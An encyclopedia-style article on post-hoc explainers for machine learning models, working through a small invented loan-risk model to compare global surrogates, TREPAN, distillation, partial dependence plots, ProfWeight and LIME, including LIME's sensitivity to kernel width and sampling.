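# Post-hoc explainers: algorithms that explain other AI models' decisions, and IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit

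## What it means to explain a model after training

A post-hoc explainer is an algorithm used to find out why an AI model gives the outputs it does, after the model has been trained. The explainer is separate from the model and does not change its decisions. Some explainers are short statistical procedures, and others are themselves trained models. Researchers were already working on explaining neural networks by the 1990s, and the wider field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the demand for explanations comes from areas where a model's output can change someone's life, such as credit, medicine and criminal justice. In 2019 IBM published AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that provides eight explanation methods through one programming interface (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019, *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*).

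The field has no agreed definition of explainability. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, found that US regulators define it as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD instead asks whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) offer a workable middle position in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. They treat an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate stand-in for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a full list of a model's internal numbers is perfectly accurate but unusable.

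### Trained classifiers and why people cannot read them

A classifier is a model that assigns cases to classes, such as "grant the loan" and "refuse the loan". As Guidotti and colleagues describe it, a learning algorithm takes a table of past cases, each with the same set of features and a known outcome, and returns a function, which is the trained classifier. Given the features of a new case, this function returns a predicted class, often by way of a score. Here f is the function, x is a single case, and f(x) is the output. When someone wants the decisions of f explained, f is called the target model.

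The learning algorithm produces f by adjusting numbers until the outputs fit the past cases. A large neural network has millions of these numbers or more, and none of them need correspond to a reason a person would recognise. So a bank can own all the code and still be unable to say why f produced a refusal for a particular customer.

Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test of readability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Under this test, a model is directly interpretable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Small decision trees and short lists of rules usually pass. But Lipton pointed out that size matters as much as type, since a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trained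 its credit models with logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, and gave interpretability as a reason.

When a model fails the test, the fallback is a post-hoc explanation, which has a more modest aim. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model functions internally, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns how the model behaved and why.

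### A loan model with three features

A small invented model makes the methods easier to compare. It describes each applicant by three yes/no features, which take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: late payments (L), high debt (D) and short credit history (S). The model computes a risk score:

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10D + 0.05S + 0.40LD

The lender refuses the loan if the risk is 0.50 or more. The last term, 0.40LD, multiplies L by D, so it adds 0.40 only when an applicant has both late payments and high debt. There are eight possible applicants.

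| | Longer credit history (S = 0) | Short credit history (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither late payments nor high debt | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| High debt only | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Late payments only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Late payments and high debt | 0.80 (refused) | 0.85 (refused) |

An applicant with all three features scores 0.85, and the lender turns that person down.

This example uses a readable model so that anyone can check an explainer's output against the formula. In practice, the formula would be hidden or far too long to read. The table shows a little more clearly than the formula that credit history changes the score by 0.05 but never changes a decision. An explanation of the score should therefore mention credit history, but an explanation of the refusal probably should not.

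### The term that two features share

Without the 0.40LD term, the model would be linear and easy to explain. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) gives the standard definition for linear models, in which a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and a baseline value. The baseline value is what the explainer substitutes for a feature it treats as absent. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, the contributions for an applicant with all three would be 0.20 for late payments, 0.10 for high debt and 0.05 for short history. They add up to 0.35, which is the difference between that applicant's score of 0.45 in the linear model and the baseline's 0.10.

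With the term back in place, the gap to explain is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and changing one feature at a time no longer gives contributions that add up to it. Starting from the baseline applicant and switching on each feature separately gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 again, which leaves 0.40 unexplained. Starting from the refused applicant and switching off each feature separately lowers the risk by 0.60 for late payments, 0.50 for high debt and 0.05 for short history. These total 1.15, which is 0.40 too much. The 0.40 comes from late payments and high debt together, and the formula doesn't assign it to either one. As Butler and colleagues put it, nobody can measure one feature's influence in such a product without fixing the other feature or averaging over it. The designer of an explainer therefore has to choose a convention for doing this.

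A single number per feature also doesn't show what kind of influence the feature has. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, separates a feature's effect on its own from its effect in combination with the applicant's other features. For late payments in the loan model, measured against the baseline applicant, those effects are 0.20 and 0.60, and Oh's scheme would label the feature "amplified". Short history has an effect of 0.05 either way. Across eight real tabular datasets and six families of model, Oh found that between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with almost the same score from SHAP, the most widely used method of this kind, got different labels. The exact share presumably depends on Oh's thresholds for the smallest effect worth counting, but it is too large to be explained by a few unusual cases. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that users may conclude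 that the model weighs each feature independently.

Instead of scoring features, an explainer can look for the smallest set of them that settles the decision. In the loan model, that set is late payments and high debt, because the lender refuses any applicant with both, whatever their credit history. The loan model's table is small enough to check by eye, but a model with 30 yes/no features has a table of more than a billion rows. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that for neural networks, the computing time for this search grows exponentially in the worst case, even if only a limited number of features can interact at once. It also gives faster algorithms for networks that meet further restrictions. Most explainers for models in general use give approximate answers.

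### What goes into an explainer and what comes out

Every explainer needs some form of access to the target model. Black-box access lets it only submit inputs and record the outputs, while white-box access also lets it read the model's internals, such as the gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes, or the activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Black-box access would be enough to work out the loan model's formula by submitting all eight applicants. With a realistic number of features, an explainer can try only a small sample of the possible inputs, so the choice of sample matters.

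A lender that bought its model from someone else may have only black-box access to it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These figures are rough, because only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire and they were reporting on themselves.

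A local explanation covers one decision, so the explainer needs the case x as well as f. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. The global explanation of the lender's decisions is a single rule: refuse anyone with both late payments and high debt. A local explanation can be true of one applicant and false of the next. For example, clearing the late payments would cut the risk by 0.60 for the refused applicant, but by only 0.20 for someone with low debt.

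A post-hoc explanation usually takes one of four forms. A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates f, either everywhere or near one case. "Refuse anyone with late payments" would be a crude surrogate for the loan model. It agrees with f on six of the eight possible applicants. Guidotti and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, as distinct from accuracy, which compares predictions with what really happened. A feature attribution is a list of numbers measuring how much each feature contributed to the output. A contrastive explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, with lower debt, the refused applicant would have scored 0.35 and received the loan. The same applicant without the late payments would have scored 0.25, so there are two correct contrastive explanations and someone has to choose between them. A prototype is a real case from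 the data, such as an earlier applicant with late payments and high debt whom the lender also refused.

### Who is asking

Which of these forms to use depends on the user's question. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe interviews with 20 designers about 16 AI applications, which produced more than 50 questions that users ask. The categories include "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", which means what to change to get a different result.

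The refused applicant mostly wants to know how to get approved. Waiting for a longer credit history would not change the decision, because the score would fall only to 0.80, and the applicant cannot undo last year's late payments. Paying down debt would work, so it is the useful answer even though late payments have the larger coefficient.

The loan officer wants to know whether this refusal is sound before signing it. For an approved loan, Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar applicants who were also approved, so that the officer can gain confidence in the model's recommendation. The equivalent for a refusal would be to show similar applicants whom the lender also refused.

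A regulator cares less about any one applicant and needs the global picture, including whether the rule treats people lawfully and whether there is good evidence that late payments should count three times as much for people who are deep in debt. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than customers do.

The developer is looking for weak spots, and the table shows one. No applicant scores between 0.35 and 0.80, so the lender could move its threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 or 0.75 without changing any decisions. A developer who believed that 0.50 had been carefully tuned would want to know that.

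These interests can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a customer the income at which it would have approved the loan. This helps the customer but reveals the bank's proprietary threshold. People also don't stay in one role. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) mentions research in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own.

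### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender's refusal letter gives unstable employment as the reason, a case close to one used by Martens and colleagues. The reason sounds sensible and the applicant may well accept it, but the loan model has no employment feature. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide the standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending because the reasons attached to it look right.

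People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is a sensible target, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degree. For example, "Refused because of late payments" is partly faithful because it names a real cause of this refusal but omits the debt, without which the refusal would not have happened.

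More recent work adds usefulness as a separate quality. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people do what they set out to do. A useful explanation need not be even roughly faithful, as a counterexample from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, an explainer for a text model highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

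Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model f, which may be a poor guide to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better faithfulness can never close this gap, because the explainer works from the model alone. For the applicant, it is the difference, in Martens and colleagues' terms, between why the system denied the credit and why the applicant is not creditworthy. Guidotti and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 US credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three main credit bureaus. A faithful explanation of one bureau's score would tell those people only about that bureau's model. With another bureau's score, they might have been refused for other reasons or not refused at all.

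## Explaining a whole model with a simpler copy, 1996 to 2018

A global surrogate is a readable imitation of a whole model. To build one, analysts run the target model on a set of inputs and fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to its answers rather than to the actual outcomes. They then measure fidelity, the share of cases on which the two models agree, using inputs that were not used for fitting. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the original model still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them.

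The loan model is small enough to query on all eight applicants. A tree that splits on late payments and then on high debt gives the rule "refuse if L and D", which agrees with the loan model on all eight. The cruder surrogate, which splits only on late payments, agrees on six and is wrong about the two applicants with late payments but low debt. Both trees copy only the model's decisions, so neither shows the risk score or how a short credit history affects it.

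### TREPAN: a decision tree from a neural network

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network using only black-box access. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data because each split divides the training cases, leaving very few for the lower splits. TREPAN can generate more cases because the network can label any input. At each node, it generates cases that meet all the conditions on the path to that node and labels them with the network. It then chooses the split using at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined.

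TREPAN expands first the node where the tree could gain the most fidelity:

Priority of a node = share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity at that node)

Suppose all eight loan applicants are equally common and the tree has split once, on late payments. The loan model approves everyone without late payments, so the node for those applicants already has perfect fidelity and a priority of zero. Half of the applicants reach the other node, where a single answer would match the loan model only half the time. Its priority is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the algorithm would split there next. TREPAN also allows splits of the form "at least m of these n conditions", so it could express the whole refusal rule as one split. It stops growing a branch when there is almost certainly only one class left there. Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 internal nodes.

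They tested TREPAN on four datasets, and fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, for example, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and a tree from the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. On another DNA task, the C4.5 tree had 155 internal nodes and the TREPAN tree had 10.

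Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved the sampling by estimating the distribution of the real inputs and drawing the invented cases from that estimate. Their trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on all 12 problems in their main comparison. They also checked whether repeated extractions produce the same explanation. Across ten trees extracted from one diabetes model, only 52% of corresponding nodes matched with 2,000 samples per estimate, and 67% with 20,000. Some of the mismatches may be trivial, because nodes counted as matching only if their thresholds were identical. Still, running the extraction again could produce a noticeably different account of the model's logic.

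### What a fidelity score can hide

The single split on late payments has a fidelity of 75% on the eight loan applicants, but so does the rule "approve everyone", which uses no information from the application. A fidelity score should therefore be compared with a baseline. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes measuring how much a surrogate improves on a stated reference predictor.

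The score also depends on the mix of cases. If only 2% of a lender's real applicants had late payments and low debt, the single split would have a fidelity of 98% but still be wrong about every one of those people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured this kind of unevenness for two types of global surrogate and found accuracy gaps of up to 13.5% for subgroups. Gaps remained even when the target model was trained on equal numbers of people from each group.

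Agreement on decisions can also conceal a wrong account of how the features work. Fitting a weighted sum to the loan model's eight scores by least squares gives:

Surrogate risk = 0.40L + 0.30D + 0.05S

With the same 0.50 threshold, this surrogate reproduces all eight decisions. But every score is off by 0.10, and the surrogate loses the interaction between late payments and high debt. It always adds 0.40 for late payments, instead of 0.20 or 0.60 depending on debt. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes this as the risk that a global surrogate smooths away distinct regimes. A more complex surrogate would keep them, but at some point it would become as hard to read as the target model.

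Even a surrogate that closely matches a model's scores can predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate that captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. On the actual costs, the network explained 87% of the variance, a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%, and the surrogate explained only 67%. The surrogate evidently missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a linear model.

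### Distillation

Other researchers copied large models into smaller ones because large models are slow and take a lot of computing power to run. In 2006 Rich Caruana and collaborators compressed a large ensemble of models into one small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea further in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and called it distillation. A small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every class, not just from the teacher's top answer. For example, given a photo of a BMW, the teacher may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" that is still many times larger than the one it assigns to "carrot". These ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises.

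Probabilities that small barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. They divide the teacher's raw class scores z by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities q:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 4 gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, which provides the student with much more information about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained alone and 74 when also trained on the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, compared with 67 for the teacher.

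That student was another neural network, and no easier to read. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a tree as the student instead. Each node applies a learned filter, a weighted sum over all the pixels, to determine which branch is more likely. The tree classified 94.45% of digits correctly when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained with help from a network that reached 99.21%. The explanation for a classification is the set of filters along its path, up to eight in this tree, and these are much harder to understand than "late payments and high debt". Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree in place of the network. By their description, it imitates the network's outputs but "works in a completely different way", so its filters explain the tree's decisions and not the network's.

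Students often don't even match their teachers' outputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled networks into students with the same design, which could in principle have copied their teachers perfectly. Agreement passed 99% on a simple digit task but was far lower on a harder image benchmark with 100 classes, and they attributed much of the gap to the difficulty of training the students. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which can happen only if the copying has failed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that fidelity always fell short of 100%. A distilled model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it explains its teacher.

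### Plotting one feature at a time

A less ambitious approach is to plot how the target model's output responds to one feature. Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot, from 2001, does this by averaging. The analyst takes every case in the dataset, sets the chosen feature j to some value v, leaves the other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats this for other values:

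PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ_i f(case i with feature j set to v)

In the loan model, with all eight applicants equally common, the average risk is 0.175 when L (late payments) is 0 and 0.575 when L is 1. The linear surrogate gave the same rise of 0.40, and the figure has the same defect here.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues proposed individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each case. Averaging these lines gives the partial dependence plot. For the loan model, the lines rise by 0.20 for applicants with low debt and by 0.60 for those with high debt, so the interaction is visible. Goldstein and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which a feature pushed the outcome steeply up for about half the cases and steeply down for the rest. The partial dependence plot was roughly flat, which wrongly suggested that the feature didn't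 matter.

Both kinds of plot can mislead when features are correlated, because changing one feature alone can create cases that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status, where such methods can end up testing pregnant men. Suppose that half of a lender's applicants have both late payments and high debt and the other half have neither. A neural network trained on them had no examples of late payments with low debt, so its output there could be almost anything. If it gave 0.90 and 0.95 where the loan formula gives 0.30 and 0.35, the partial dependence for late payments would jump from 0.575 to 0.875, even if every real applicant's score stayed the same. The plot would average the network's outputs accurately, but half of those outputs would be for a combination that no real applicant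 has. TREPAN runs a similar risk, because it draws the values of its invented cases from each feature's distribution separately.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated the problem with two strongly correlated features and 50 neural networks, each trained on fresh data. Many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each real case in an interval, it measures how much the model's output changes between the interval's lower and upper edges. It then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range. Because no case moves far from its real values, the method doesn't rely on the model's output in regions without data. It also needs 25 times fewer runs of the model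 than a partial dependence plot with 50 points. According to Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, practitioners have widely adopted accumulated local effects plots.

### ProfWeight: using a network to train a better simple model

Surrogates and distilled students learn from the target model's answers. ProfWeight, an IBM Research method presented in *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018), instead uses the network to measure how hard each training example is. This requires white-box access to the network.

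The method starts with a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The researchers attach a probe, a small linear classifier, to each of several layers. Each probe tries to predict the correct class from the activations at its layer alone. For each training example, the researchers record the probability that each probe gives to the true label. These probabilities form a curve from the early layers to the late ones, called the example's confidence profile. An easy example, such as a neatly written 4, scores high from the early layers on, while a badly written one scores high only near the end or never.

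Next they train the simple model once in the ordinary way and keep only the probes that are more accurate than it is, on the principle that a teacher should know at least as much as the student. The weight of an example is the average of its confidences over the probes they keep:

w_i = (1/|I|) Σ_{u in I} c_iu

Here I is the set of probes they keep, and c_iu is probe u's confidence in the true label of example i. In a second version, a small neural network learns to turn the confidences into weights. Finally, they retrain the simple model on the same examples with the true labels, but count each example's errors in proportion to its weight.

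The loan formula has no layers to probe, so suppose instead that a lender has trained a network on past loans and kept three probes. One borrower had no late payments and repaid. The probes gave "repaid" probabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, which average to a weight of 0.83. Another borrower repaid despite late payments and high debt. The probes gave 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which average to a weight of 0.20. In the retraining, the first borrower counts about four times as much as the second. The idea is that a small model has little capacity, which should go to typical cases rather than exceptions.

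Dhurandhar and colleagues tested ProfWeight on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, where the simple models were shortened versions of a 15-block network. They also tested it on a decision tree using data from a chip factory, with 5,104 measurements for each of about 100,000 silicon wafers. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training method | Images, 3-block network | Images, 9-block network | Factory decision tree |
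|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.2% | 79.9% | 74.3% |
| Distillation | 65.8% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
| Weights from the last layer only | 76.3% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| ProfWeight, averaged confidences | 76.6% | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| ProfWeight, learned weights | 77.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| The full network | 84.5% | 84.5% | 91.2% |

The factory result is the impressive one, because the tree gained 13 percentage points, while the extraction method of Bastani and colleagues reached only 77.5% on the same task. On the images, most of the gain of three to four points came from the last layer alone, and the full profile added little. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a very accurate network is confident about nearly everything by its last layer, so the last layer's weights are almost equal and only the earlier layers separate easy examples from hard ones. The comparison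 with distillation on the images may be unfair, since they chose a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the teacher's probabilities instead of softening them.

The retrained tree is a better simple model, but it may not explain the network faithfully. It was trained on the true labels, not the network's answers, and Dhurandhar and colleagues report its accuracy but not how often it agrees with the network. The tree is right on 87.3% of wafers and the network on 91.2%, so the two could agree on as few as 78.5% or as many as 96.1%. They probably disagree mostly on the hard cases, because the weighting gives those cases less influence on the tree's training. An engineer who uses the tree in place of the network can read the reasons for its decisions directly, as with the Boolean rules that other methods learn from data. But if the network makes the decision, the tree may give the wrong reason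 for it.

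## LIME, 2016: a simple model fitted around one decision

A global surrogate has to be roughly right about every case at once, which is why the linear one fitted to the loan model gave late payments the same 0.40 for everybody. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, has a smaller aim. It fits a simple model that only needs to match the target model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with black-box access, so it can explain any classifier. By January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited theirs, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

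### How the algorithm works

LIME starts by rewriting the case in a form that people can read. A text becomes a list of its words, even if the target model uses a less readable form. An image becomes a list of super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a table of numbers, the usual software divides each column into ranges and records whether a value falls in the same range as the case's value (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*).

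Next, LIME makes perturbed copies of the case by switching off a random selection of these components, which means deleting words or greying out patches. It runs the target model on every copy and records the outputs. Then it fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The coefficients of the weighted sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

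ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises Loss(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Loss(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−dist(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, z is a perturbed copy in the form that the target model f accepts, and z′ is the same copy written with a 1 for each component switched on and a 0 for each switched off. G is the family of simple models allowed, g is one of them, and ξ(x) is the one selected. The sum runs over all the copies. The kernel π_x(z) is the weight of a copy, dist measures distance, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with up to K components and to infinity for longer ones, to rule them out.

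Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K components with Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then sets their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining how Google's Inception network classified an image took about ten minutes.

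### The refused applicant

The applicant with late payments (L), high debt (D) and a short credit history (S) has only eight possible copies, so there is no need to sample. Let the squared distance be k, the number of features switched off. A kernel width of about 0.95 then makes each copy's weight (1/3)^k. The least-squares fit is:

LIME's risk = −0.125 + 0.50L + 0.40D + 0.05S

| Features left on | Weight | Loan model | LIME's fit |
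|---|---|---|---|
| L, D and S | 1 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| L and D | 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| L and S | 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.425 |
| D and S | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| L | 1/9 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/9 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| S | 1/9 | 0.15 | −0.075 |
| None | 1/27 | 0.10 | −0.125 |

The simple model fits closely for the applicant but poorly at the bottom of the table, where it predicts impossible negative risks. This is by design, because the copies there carry little weight. The 0.50 for late payments is a weighted average of their effect with high debt, 0.60, and without it, 0.20. It is closer to 0.60 because copies with high debt carry three quarters of the total weight.

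LIME can also explain the refusal instead of the score, by setting f to 1 for "refused" and 0 for "approved". With the same weights, late payments and high debt then get 0.75 each, and credit history correctly gets zero. But the applicant can't tell from two coefficients of 0.75 that the lender refuses only people who have both problems, because a weighted sum can't express "both".

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the target model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of components can also limit what LIME explains. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They suggested reporting, alongside the explanation, how well g fits the perturbed copies. For the applicant's score, g accounts for 93% of the weighted variance.

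### SP-LIME: choosing which explanations to read

A person who wants to judge the whole model could read many local explanations, but probably not thousands. SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick") chooses a few. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The algorithm explains every case in a dataset and stores the sizes of the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is

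I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME adds cases one at a time, always taking the one that increases coverage most. This shortcut guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose a lender with a more complicated model has four explanations, in which every coefficient is 1. Two list late payments and high debt, one lists only late payments, and one lists only short credit history. The importances are 1.73 for late payments, 1.41 for debt and 1 for credit history. With a budget of two, SP-LIME picks one of the first pair and then the credit history explanation, because the other two would add no new features. The reader still has to work out how far each explanation applies to other applicants.

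### The 2016 experiments

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues used models whose important features they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten features for any one review. On average, LIME's ten-word explanations included more than 90% of the features that the models used. A simpler explainer, which removed words one at a time, did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in small models, but weaker evidence that its coefficients are right, since the test only counted whether a feature appeared in the explanation.

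The experiments with people were about spotting bad models. In one, a classifier sorted posts from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words by hand, trained a second classifier, and tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

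| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier with the higher test score was the worse one in the real world. Crowd workers without machine learning expertise, 100 in each condition, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and had to pick the one that would do better in the real world. They chose correctly most often with LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME. They also did well with the simpler word-removal explainer, so some of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable explanation.

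In a follow-up, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it after each of three rounds. With SP-LIME choosing the examples, the workers removed about 200 words on average and spent just under 11 minutes per classifier. Accuracy on the new web pages improved.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course. The ten included a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The students then saw the same ten predictions with LIME's explanations.

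| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The flaw was also very easy to see once a picture highlighted the background. Users would find it much harder to notice a model misusing income or postcode.

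### Kernel width

The user has to decide what counts as "near", and this choice can change the explanation a lot. In the loan example, an extremely narrow kernel gives late payments a weight of 0.60 and debt 0.50, which are the effects of removing each one from this applicant alone. An extremely wide kernel gives 0.40 and 0.30, the same as the global surrogate. These weights are also correct, but they describe the model's overall behavior rather than this one decision.

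The default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features (Stadler, Müller and Harman, *Green LIME*, 2025), or about 1.3 for three features. The software's version of the kernel divides the squared distance by 2σ² instead of σ², so each switched-off feature would reduce a copy's weight by only a quarter. Late payments would get 0.43 and debt 0.33. The explanation would be mostly global, though the user believes it is local.

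Garreau and von Luxburg worked out exactly how LIME explains a simple model, f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores eight other features. LIME gave the ignored features coefficients of about zero. But although x₁ and x₂ matter equally, LIME gave them coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished while that of x₁ did not, so a user would have concluded that the model ignored x₂. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis and finds that coefficients can vanish in the same way. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) shows that small and large widths can give very different attributions for cases near a class boundary, which are often the cases people most want explained.

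One fix, OptiLIME, searches for a width that balances fidelity against stability. This is better than a fixed default, but it can't determine which of the two questions about late payments the user meant to ask.

### Different explanations from the same case

When the input has more than a few features, LIME has to sample its altered copies at random, so a second run uses different copies and may give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later test results mostly contradict this.

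In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using 1,000 copies and asking for the top five features each time. Only three features appeared in every run. The results were much less consistent for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 features. Two runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another.

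Their fix, S-LIME, runs a statistical test each time it selects a feature. If the best candidate's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, it generates more copies and tests again. With a limit of 100,000 copies, its runs always agreed on the top feature for each patient. That limit is a hundred times the number of queries LIME used, which matters if the target model is slow or each query costs money.

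*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced much of the instability on images to the kernel. At the default width of 0.25, switching off one patch cuts a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth. A typical copy of a 20-patch image has half its patches switched off, and its weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. With so little weight on the copies, the penalty that LIME's software puts on large coefficients pulls the explanation towards zero. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the overlap between the top 20 patches from different runs was only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tan and colleagues instead draw most copies close to the original and weight them all equally. This method has the same target as LIME's weighted fit but gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

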